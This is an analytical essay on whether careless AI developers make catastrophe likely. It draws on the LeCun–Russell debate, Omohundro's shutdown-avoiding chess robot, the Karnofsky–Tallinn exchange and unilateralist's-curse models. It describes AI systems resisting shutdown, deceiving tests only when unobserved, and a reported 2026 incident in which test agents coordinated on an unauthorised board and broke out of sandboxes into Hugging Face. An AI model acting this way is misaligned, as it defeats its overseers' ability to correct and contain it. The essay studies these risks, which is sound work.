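# Careful and careless AI developers: whether safety theory can influence who builds AGI and how

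## The careful developer, the careless developer and safety theory

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe, and part of the disagreement is about developers. One side holds that dangerous designs are easy to recognise, so nobody competent enough to build a very powerful AI system would choose one. The other side answers that many organisations are trying to build such systems, that they differ in how skilled and scrupulous they are, and that one of them will eventually use a dangerous design. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that a developer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a superintelligent machine's goals. In the same exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, the researcher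 Yoshua Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly. The dispute is therefore nicknamed "the stupid developer versus the careful developer", though it goes back to arguments in the 2000s over "Friendly AI", an early name for AI with harmless goals.

In this dispute, a developer is the organisation or team that builds and trains an AI system. A careful developer, unlike a careless one, looks for dangers in a design before building it and accepts delay or cost to avoid them. A catastrophic design is one that would do irreversible harm on a very large scale if built and run at sufficient capability. Safety theory is the body of general results and arguments about which AI designs are dangerous and which are safe, as distinct from the testing of any one product.

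Both sides have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers have never agreed on the exact threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), sets it higher, at the level of a human expert in basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, partly on the ground that human ability is not general and so makes a poor yardstick. The exact threshold probably matters less here than it seems to, because a system well below it could be dangerous. Bengio gives the example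 of an AI that matches the best human researchers only at AI research. Its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies and have them all work on the next system.

### What a theoretical warning looks like

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose goal is to play chess. Nobody programs it to protect itself, but if it is good at working out how to achieve its goal, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. He argued that without special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

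Some arithmetic shows why the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose its score is the number of games it plays, it has time for 100, and there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off after 50. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 games. If it disables the switch, it gets 100. Disabling the switch would still give the higher score if the chance of shutdown were one in a thousand, because nothing in the score counts against it. If disabling the switch also subtracts ten points, the comparison becomes 95 against 90, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

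That extra term is the sort of safeguard LeCun thought any competent developer would include, and it works for one robot with one switch. But the new score doesn't penalise the robot for persuading the owner to stay away from the switch. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen no evidence that good goals are extremely hard to design, but that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

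Almost any other simple goal would give the robot the same reason to stay on as chess does, along with reasons to gather resources and resist changes to its goal. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but Omohundro thinks they matter little for real systems.

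How much follows from instrumental convergence is contested. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines. In a toy version, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutting down closes off every later option, so the best policies tend to avoid it. This result covers shutdown but not harm to people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. An argument for catastrophe would need the further premise that an agent would see the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to avoid being shut down.

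*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument for catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and if human welfare is among them, it might accept shutdown rather than do something that would wipe people out. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that the agent gives human welfare no weight, or that its other goals can outweigh it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that agents will pursue power by default holds at least some truth but may predict little about an agent whose goals nobody knows. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people. An essay at HumanProgress goes further and calls the idea an over-extended analogy with evolved animals, arguing that a properly designed AI would have conditional goals under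 outside control.

That last objection depends heavily on the words "properly designed". Both sides can accept that a powerful system with a fixed goal and no safeguards would be dangerous, and that a system with the right safeguards would not be. They disagree about how hard the safeguards are to get right and whether every developer will bother.

### Four kinds of carelessness

A developer can fail to act on a warning like this because it does not know about the danger, does not believe in it, is in too much of a hurry, or does not care about it. Suppose four companies are each building an agent with a fixed goal and an off switch, and someone sends each of them Omohundro's 2008 paper.

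A small firm makes software that keeps warehouses stocked. Its engineers come from logistics and have never heard of instrumental convergence, so they score their agent only on how full the shelves are. The lead engineer reads the paper and recognises the firm's scoring rule in it. The team spends the next month changing the rule and testing what the agent does when someone tries to stop it. They had been careless only because they did not know about the problem, and reading the paper fixed that, though they may still get the new rule wrong.

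The director of a robotics lab read the paper years ago and thinks it is confused. She says self-preservation comes from evolution, and her robots did not evolve. Sending her another copy will not change her mind. Omohundro often met this reaction. He had expected audiences to hear the argument and start thinking about safe designs, but some people stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that the argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. The director might be persuaded if she saw one of her own robots avoid being switched off. She might also be right, given the doubts above. Her disbelief makes her careless only if it stops her from testing the off switch.

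The management of a company that sells AI assistants might accept every step of the paper's argument and still put off safety testing. If the safety team asks for two months to test shutdown behaviour but a rival will release its product in three weeks, the company may release first and promise to test later. It lacks time, which it could get from a truce with the rival or from a rule that binds them both. Developers in a hurry can also come to doubt the argument. As Bengio points out, the uncertainty about future risks is so large that developers can easily convince themselves they will find a good enough solution.

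The last company is an investment fund that wants an agent to trade for it. Its founder puts the chance of an irreversible disaster at one in fifty and goes ahead, because the profits will be his and most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and Bengio compares it with the conduct of fossil fuel companies on climate change. He also mentions a small minority who would welcome rule by AI and so would not be deterred by the disaster.

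Some real developers may be like the fund, rather than like the assistant company, which would slow down if the others did. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, that too many of the actors genuinely want to race. This is one insider's judgement, but it matters because a truce would free the assistant company to run its tests without changing what the fund does.

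Outsiders will often find it hard to tell these four companies apart, because all of them start with the same untested agent. A founder who does not mind the risk also has a strong motive to say that he does not think it is real.

### One standard for "careful"

The definition of a careful developer given above is loose: some looking, some willingness to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on safety theory), once wrote down something much stricter. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would need. His answer dates from November 2017, and a colleague published it in May 2022. In it Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, grades a project on six counts, several of which concern alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. To reach "adequate",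 a project needs roughly the following:

- Trustworthy command: everyone with legal or practical control, up to the last board member, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is.
- Research closure: the project can keep its code and ideas from getting out, and people inside it learn only what their own work requires.
- Strong operational security: no major government could steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort, which means vetted staff, guards, and servers with no outside connection.
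- Common good commitment: the people in charge put not destroying humanity ahead of their own schemes for improving the world, and have an explicit long-run aim that takes in everyone's interests.
- Alignment mindset: someone who can invent deep new safety measures has the final technical say, and everybody else expects the job to be terribly hard.
- Requisite resources: the project has the computing power, talent and unpublished knowledge to finish two years ahead of anyone else.

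The lower grades show how much he thought projects had to improve. The lowest security grade requires only that random people cannot wander through the building.

This is one author's standard, and Yudkowsky himself said that no project in 2017 met it or came close. Its strict demands on secrecy and security rest on a forecast that a developer will spend at least a year with an AGI it cannot yet align for the task at hand, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and run it at full power. Someone who expects a slower and more forgiving transition has less reason to insist on these protections, and may worry that such a closed project would escape outside scrutiny. Yudkowsky also wrote that meeting the alignment requirement essentially meant trusting either him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception, so hardly anyone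 outside that circle could apply it.

Even so, the list is useful here because it shows how few of the criteria depend on theory. Knowing the arguments bears on alignment mindset and on part of trustworthy command, while the other criteria concern security, motives and money. Even for alignment mindset, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write down a scheme, give it to a brilliant programmer of ordinary caution, and expect success. Some of the scheme's ideas will turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody has to notice before they cause a disaster.

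### Who is building it

At the end of 2026 the leading developers are mostly large American companies. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from four of them between January and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. In October Meta launched a new family of models that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). SpaceXSI is testing Grok 4.8 with some users, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. In China, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November, and DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash, which Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) lists among the leading models. V4.1-Flash is open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it.

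None of them appears to have the two-year lead on Yudkowsky's list. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that the top models tie on one widely used index unless Anthropic's runs at its most expensive setting. A developer could be hiding something much better, but the public record suggests a close contest among companies of varying caution.

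That leaves two questions: who will build AGI, and whether theory can change how they do it.

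## The argument that only a foolish developer would build a catastrophic AI

LeCun's remark that a developer would have to be stupid to leave out safeguards is the short form of an argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A developer can recognise a catastrophic design before building it.
2. A safe alternative exists at a cost the developer can bear.
3. Anyone able to build AGI is able to see the danger and the alternative.
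4. Whoever sees them will choose the alternative.

If all four are true, no developer able to build AGI will build a catastrophic one. A foolish developer might try to build AGI, but would fail.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. "Anyone" and "whoever" have to cover every developer, or the argument shows only that most developers won't build a catastrophic AI. Developers also have to be able to spot subtle flaws in advance as well as obvious ones, because a design can be catastrophic due to a flaw that nobody has noticed. For example, it is much harder to see that a car's brakes will fail in one rare situation than to see that the car has no brakes.

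### Cars without brakes

LeCun set out most of this in 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article arguing that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an objection from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who described a grimmer version of Omohundro's chess robot. Russell's robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it has a button that switches off a person who might switch it off. However small the chance that the person would do so, the robot's best policy includes pressing the button.

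LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but he thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where such clever designers could be so foolish. He said Russell's warning was like warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

LeCun also proposed fallbacks in case a safeguard failed. Developers could add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved. People could attack the machine physically, since even a superintelligent one would have vulnerable parts. They could also build a second machine solely to stop the first. LeCun expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing power, because he believed specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador added that killing people is a bad plan for most robots, because people would fight back.

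These fallbacks are less reassuring than the brakes, because the second machine would also need an objective, and its designers could get that wrong too. LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, much as some training methods use one neural network to judge the output of another. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge goes wrong because it settles on one kind of output that scores well. He thought research might solve this problem, so the method is not yet a safeguard that every competent developer would know how to install.

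Russell argued that developers routinely build machines whose objectives do not match human values. Social media companies had built systems to maximise clicks, and photo-labelling systems minimised total errors, treating every mistake as equally bad. LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He meant this to show that a developer can correct an objective when bad effects appear, but it supported Russell's point better than Russell's own examples. Russell asked why Facebook had needed to correct its objective. The platform was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and its developers had still given it the wrong objective.

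They both seem right about Facebook. The company did not see the problem beforehand, and it did change course. LeCun then listed points he thought he and Russell might agree on, the first being that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change. This is sensible, but it concedes much of the original argument. If developers cannot foresee all the consequences of an objective, they cannot always recognise a dangerous design before building it, and LeCun has to rely on the different claim that they will recognise it soon enough afterwards.

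He thought they would, because he believed a threat to humanity's existence has to be designed as one. Russell countered that people set up fossil fuel companies to make a profit, and the companies endanger the climate even though nobody designed them to. This is a good counterexample to the claim about design, but a weaker guide to AI. As LeCun pointed out, people can change a machine's objective directly, whereas they can influence people and organisations only from outside, through means such as laws and education.

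Bengio worried about how much time there would be to correct mistakes. A badly chosen objective does limited, local damage when the agent is weak. More capable agents are better at exploiting the gap between what the rules say and what people want, and they do more harm when they exploit it, which leaves less time to react. He also suspected that the two sides had different standards. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, but Russell would not be, because everyone's survival was at stake.

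### Planning tools and master programs

Karnofsky had made a more careful version of the argument eight years earlier. At the time, he ran GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) did useful work. He discussed the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, by phone and then in six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn thought the probability of an AGI disaster was in double digits. Karnofsky doubted that a very powerful AI would need to act in the world.

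He pictured something like Google Maps, but for any goal. The user states a goal, and the program goes through a very long list of possible actions, predicts the result of each, and scores it against that goal. It then displays the highest-scoring action with its expected consequences, and stops. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. A user who dislikes the plan can add a constraint and run the program again, as a driver can ask for a different route.

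Karnofsky's Google Maps example applies the foolish-developer argument to one design. Google Maps does not drive the car, and although somebody could connect it to the steering wheel, Karnofsky thought this "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On this argument, the ordinary version is safe, and people would have to go out of their way to make it dangerous.

Tallinn thought they would hardly have to go out of their way. He described a "master program", a short loop that asks the tool for the best action, carries it out, and asks again. In his example, the loop sends over the internet whatever data the tool predicts will most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Someone might connect such a program on purpose, or a bug might do it. Even a well-meaning owner could do great damage with a slightly ambiguous question. When Tallinn asked, Karnofsky said the loop would probably,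 though not definitely, be trivial to add. He had more or less given up the claim that this step would not be easy, but could still argue that it would not be tempting.

Tallinn gave several reasons why developers might be tempted to take risks. If several groups had such tools, each would be under pressure to cut the time its tool spent waiting for a human. Software teams always need programmers, so a half-finished AGI that could program would be hard to leave idle. He also thought that unsafe designs are easier to write, because a safe system would have to stop at a good-enough result and have limited contact with the world, while a program that simply maximizes some quantity needs neither restriction. Many of the AI developers he had talked to did not know about these problems, so he did not assume that people able to build such systems would see the danger.

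Karnofsky agreed that rivalry would put heavy pressure on the owners, but he thought a greedy owner would want superweapons or medical breakthroughs as soon as possible, and would ask the tool for those before asking it to rewrite itself. Even a week's lead might be enough to build an advantage that nobody could overcome. Someone who wanted to rule the world would also be very keen to avoid a machine that acts on its own, particularly if he had read the Singularity Institute's warnings.

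This repair is clever because a developer who sees the danger needs only self-interest to avoid it, whereas LeCun's version seemed to require good sense and some goodwill. But it works only against accidents. Karnofsky's greedy owner still takes over the world, which most people would call a catastrophe. The repair also assumes that the owner has a comfortable lead. An owner who thinks a rival is an hour behind may not feel able to read each plan before acting on it, as an owner with a week's lead could.

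Karnofsky said in the exchange that the first "reckless and unethical person" to switch on such a tool would probably win, so he thought it very unlikely that several such people would be running one at the same time. He never said that the careful developer would get there first. If this is right, the outcome depends heavily on the character of whoever finishes first, which is an odd basis for arguing that nobody would build something catastrophic.

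They also disagreed about whether the tool itself would be safe. Tallinn asked what it would do with a very hard question, and what would stop it from taking over more computers to work out the answer. Karnofsky saw no reason why it would do that. He thought prediction was a calculation like any other, and that a person can think through the consequences of an action without performing it. Tallinn suspected that the word "predict" left all the difficult parts unexplained. Neither could settle this in 2011, since nobody knew how such a predictor would work inside.

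Towards the end of the discussion, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as a prediction that the first AGI would be a planning tool, that the tool would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a more dangerous kind of AI. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary was close enough to his position, but replied that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long string of conditions. He is right, and the same can be done with predictions of disaster. Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed mostly about philosophy and about how people would use AI, and much less about computer science.

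The leading developers have moved beyond tools to build agents, programs that carry out their own plans, and they connect these agents to other software to make them more useful. The people doing this are not obviously unreasonable. This doesn't cleanly refute Karnofsky, because he was talking about a tool powerful enough to conquer the world, and a developer might well be more careful with such a tool. Still, people have connected every weaker version they could to other software, so the temptation to do the same with a more powerful one seems unlikely to disappear.

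### Testing like an aircraft manufacturer

LeCun later compared AI to aircraft in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that fearing a slightly flawed superintelligent system would take over as soon as someone turned it on was like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. In his view, anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering that most outsiders could not follow, and he expects the same of AI.

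TIME's editors added a note at this point saying that the trial and error behind aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. This doesn't refute the comparison, but it shows that the comparison depends on people being able to learn from a failure and try again. A crash kills the people on board, but investigators work out what went wrong, and the next aircraft is safer. If the first serious failure of an AGI were irreversible, nobody would be able to build the next one.

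LeCun proposes hard-wiring a set of objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He thinks writing those objectives is somewhat like writing laws for people. In the same interview he called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that nobody had begun to solve, because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. He may be right about both, but then the claim that developers can make AI safe without giving up too much is a forecast, made before anyone knows what a safe design would require.

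Another difficulty with borrowing the methods of aircraft engineers is that engineers who need something to work the first time usually know exactly what it is supposed to do. The makers of a lift can write down how it should behave at every floor and with every load, and then check that it does. Nobody could write such a list for an AGI, because its value would come largely from doing things nobody had thought of. A developer could instead list only what the system must not do, such as break the law, but would still have to make sure it obeyed in situations the tests did not cover, just as brakes that never fail on a dry road may fail on ice. For an AGI, the most important untested situation is its first real opportunity to take power, and no one can stage that safely in a laboratory.

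Karnofsky himself later described, in the Cold Takes blog essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, how developers could test their systems, fix the problems they found and still fail. In his scenario, companies start with customer service systems that sometimes give false information or offensive replies. They penalise these answers in training, the problem becomes much rarer, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later systems do scientific research and trade on financial markets, and some of them fake their data or steal money through security holes. The companies respond as before, inventing more test situations and training against the bad behaviour, and recorded incidents fall again.

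The fall has more than one possible explanation. The training may have made the systems less deceptive, or better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would get caught, so that they misbehave only when no one is likely to find out. The developer's chart would look the same in each case. Karnofsky compares this to the case of Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping unusually well. Karnofsky names a second problem after King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave them the kingdom. AI systems that behave well while people are in charge may likewise stop doing so once people no longer are.

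The developers in the story are not stupid, since they look for dangers and repair every one they notice, but they are not especially careful either. When one employee argues that the company should not go ahead until it can show the risk is low, another replies that a less cautious company would take its place. Karnofsky also describes companies telling their AI systems to design a car that outsells every other car, or to find a way to make money in the markets. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that developers were unlikely to give an AGI open-ended tasks with full authority to act in the world.

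It is only a story, and Karnofsky says his case for worry is far from conclusive. Training by trial and error might work, especially if developers avoid mistakes in their feedback. But the Armstrong problem makes it plausible that a developer who had built a deceptive system could get the same test results as one who had not. That possibility weakens the claim that developers can recognise a catastrophic design, even if deceptive systems are unlikely.

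### Skill and corner-cutting

Even if the danger is visible and the remedy is affordable, the argument still relies on reckless developers being too incompetent to build AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book about superintelligence. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose management knew about flaws in a flight control system on the 737 MAX and played them down. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, giants in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the pressure to get high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. They suspect that a culture of clever corner-cutting may not have made either company less competitive, even after the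 settlements.

The two cases show that a company can be very good at engineering and still be careless. The Boeing case is especially awkward for LeCun's argument, because he uses airliners as his model of how safety improves. The 737 MAX came from one of the world's most experienced manufacturers, decades after the first transatlantic jets, and its engineers had all the knowledge gained from earlier crashes.

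But two examples cannot show how often corner-cutters win. Volkswagen and Boeing already had factories, customers and experienced staff when they cut corners, and neither was trying to be first with an invention nobody understood. A careless developer of a new technology might waste years on systems that don't work. Both companies also got caught, and LeCun's argument relies on that kind of correction.

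As an example from AI, Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce headlines from July 2025 reporting that Elon Musk's company xAI had won a contract with the US Department of Defense even though the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. They do not think much better of Anthropic, which many people consider the most safety-minded developer. They say it changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it turns out it can't meet them.

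They think the danger goes well beyond corner-cutting, and that no team using anything like current methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, the only safe option is not to build one, which no AI company will want to accept. How careful the developer is would then make little difference to the outcome, except that a careful developer might stop.

### LeCun's reply

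LeCun can accept many of these points, since he never claimed that developers would make no mistakes. In the 2019 debate he mentioned that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and he expected AI to have its own failures. He thinks safeguards will improve as the systems do, because each generation of AI will be only somewhat more capable than the last, and developers will find its faults while it is still too weak to do irreversible harm and carry the repairs over to the next. He also imagined AI systems that would police other AI systems. A careless developer's system would then have to get past defences built by better developers, so safety would not depend on every developer being sensible.

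This is a better argument than the one about stupidity, but it works only if progress is gradual enough. LeCun himself relied on gradual progress in remarks he made in Seoul on 12 October 2026, reported by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Because AI evolves gradually across many fields, he thinks an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that developers can adjust language models to avoid giving dangerous answers, and that apart from mathematics and software development, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up.

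That exception is large, because mathematics and software make up much of the work of AI research. A system that is good at both could speed up the development of its successors. Progress might still be gradual, but the people testing each generation would have less time before the next one arrived. LeCun's remark also depends heavily on "proper safety standards" being in place. He made it while arguing against calls to slow AI development, and the people making those calls doubt that adequate safeguards will be ready in time.

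LeCun also defends his position on technical grounds. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September that large language models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. If he is right, the companies now in the lead are not on the way to AGI, and we may learn little from their mistakes about whoever eventually builds it. LeCun hopes that his own company, AMI Labs, will contribute to a different approach, based on models that learn how the physical world behaves. That approach would need safeguards too, so he could be right about language models and still be wrong that nobody would build a catastrophic system. He also competes with the companies he criticises, as Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes.

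### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in isolated test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published reports on the incident, and METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, investigated it separately. Shin summarises the main findings in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t the answer*. The agents had been working separately until they discovered one another on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 of them joined the conversation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Shin describes the agents as fixated on tasks that seemed impossible to solve. Shin also cites a New York Times podcast in which it was unclear whether OpenAI had stopped all the agents, but notes that this assessment may since have changed.

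LeCun was unmoved when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune at the start of October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) sums up his explanation of the rogue agents as leaky sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software). According to Perfil, he said that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them and that the sandboxes were horribly designed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also blamed people, telling CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the hack, not "a bunch of agents". Perfil observes that the two men made the same diagnosis but drew opposite conclusions. LeCun infers that there is nothing to be afraid of, while Bessent infers that the companies should answer for what happened.

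LeCun's explanation fits badly with his 2019 claim that nobody competent would build a car without brakes. By his own account, one of the most capable AI developers in the world has now built a car with terrible brakes. If he is right about the sandboxes, a developer that can build powerful agents may still lack the ability, or the patience, to contain them. The break-in also looks more like Tallinn's worry than Karnofsky's picture of reasonable people who connect an AI to the world only once they are confident that it is safe, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a leak and not because OpenAI decided they should.

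It is less clear that OpenAI was foolish. Designs tend to look terrible once people know how they failed, and containing more than a thousand agents that can write software may be very difficult even for people who are trying hard. The message board would have made it harder, because anything one agent discovered could help the others. Alternatively, the company may have known how to build a better sandbox and not taken the time. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had pointed out the weakness beforehand, how long a repair would have taken, and whether a deadline got in the way, none of which can be learned from the number of agents and messages.

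Any of these explanations would weaken the argument, each in a different way. If the error was foolish, then a frontier developer can be foolish. If containment is hard, then safety takes more effort than LeCun supposed. And if OpenAI was in a hurry, then a developer saw a danger, had a remedy and went ahead without using it.

The break-in is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The agents attacked another company's systems, which is serious but not irreversible on a large scale, and investigators could later reconstruct what had happened from the messages. The agents crossed forbidden boundaries to complete a task, which does not show that they would disempower people to avoid being switched off. One incident is also too little to establish how often such things happen, or whether more capable agents would do worse. LeCun could reasonably compare this to an early jetliner losing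 a wing and expect the next sandbox to be better. That expectation depends on developers, including OpenAI's rivals, learning from small failures before they have a large one.

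## Why one careless developer could be enough

If most developers learn from small failures, as LeCun expects, whether that is enough depends on how much harm the others could do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single defector can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, such as enough legislators to pass a law. A local strategy needs only one group with the talent and money to finish a particular task.

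He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing global politics. Majoritarian strategies take decades and sometimes work. He considered unanimous strategies impossible.

If a majoritarian strategy can work for AI, it is very good news that most developers are careful. They will copy one another's successes, and the law can penalise developers whose systems do damage. Accidents will still happen, but society can survive them. Yudkowsky's condition for such a strategy is that no single defector can do catastrophic damage to the whole world. If one can, safety becomes a unanimous problem, in which every developer has to be careful. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

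Yudkowsky also wrote that people have no more say over whether this condition holds than over the speed of light, because it depends on which AI designs are possible. This seems too strong, since the damage an AI could do also depends on how secure the world's software is and how quickly laboratories can produce a vaccine, and people can improve both. But no developer can make the condition true just by being careful with its own system.

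### The chance that at least one goes ahead

Suppose n developers are able to build a catastrophic design, and each goes ahead with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, this is 41% for five developers and 88% for twenty, even though each is very likely to hold back. With twenty developers, p would have to be at most about 0.5% to keep the chance that at least one goes ahead under 10%. The number of developers able to build the design also tends to grow as technical knowledge spreads.

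Real developers are not equally careful, and this raises the risk. Suppose four of the five have a 1% chance of going ahead and the fifth has a 46% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 41% to 48%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the fifth developer, so making the other four even more careful would hardly reduce it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers, and face similar pressure from investors. If they all made the same decision, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 10% however many there were. In a less extreme case, there is a one in five chance that a mistaken proof of safety becomes popular. If it does, each developer independently goes ahead with probability one half. Otherwise, they all hold back. Each developer still has a 10% chance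 of going ahead overall, but the chance that at least one of twenty does is about 20%, instead of the 88% it would be if their decisions were fully independent.

So if p stays the same, positive correlation lowers the chance that at least one developer goes ahead. But the causes of correlation may also raise p, as when developers in a race are all tempted to spend less on safety. Correlation can also be negative, for example if one company's restraint leaves a gap in the market that another rushes to fill. The chance of at least one going ahead could then be as high as 50% for five developers.

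Nobody knows p, so none of these figures is a forecast. They show that even if most developers are careful, the chance that at least one is careless can be high.

### When everyone is equally careful

Putting better people in charge of the fifth developer might not solve the problem, because it can arise even when everyone is equally careful and wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs, so it sprays and cools the planet for everyone. As a real example, they note that many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly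 saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to switch on a powerful new system. The true value of doing so is −1, so it would be a mistake. Their errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each developer goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

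A developer gets this wrong only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five gets it wrong is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%. With four developers the chance is almost exactly 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

In this case, the developer who goes ahead has assessed the system as competently and carefully as everyone else and believes that it will do good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

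The model also leaves out that real developers stand to profit from going ahead, which would make mistakes more frequent. But their errors will overlap if they all rely on the same tests, so the model probably exaggerates the effect of adding developers.

Safety theory could also help a group of developers who are already careful. In the model, if better theory halved the typical error, the chance that at least one of the five would go ahead would fall from 58% to 11%, without any change in their motives. But this works only if all five use the theory, and if it contains a mistake, they may all make the same one.

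### Remedies, and what they block

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more often than they would if they followed only their own judgment, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

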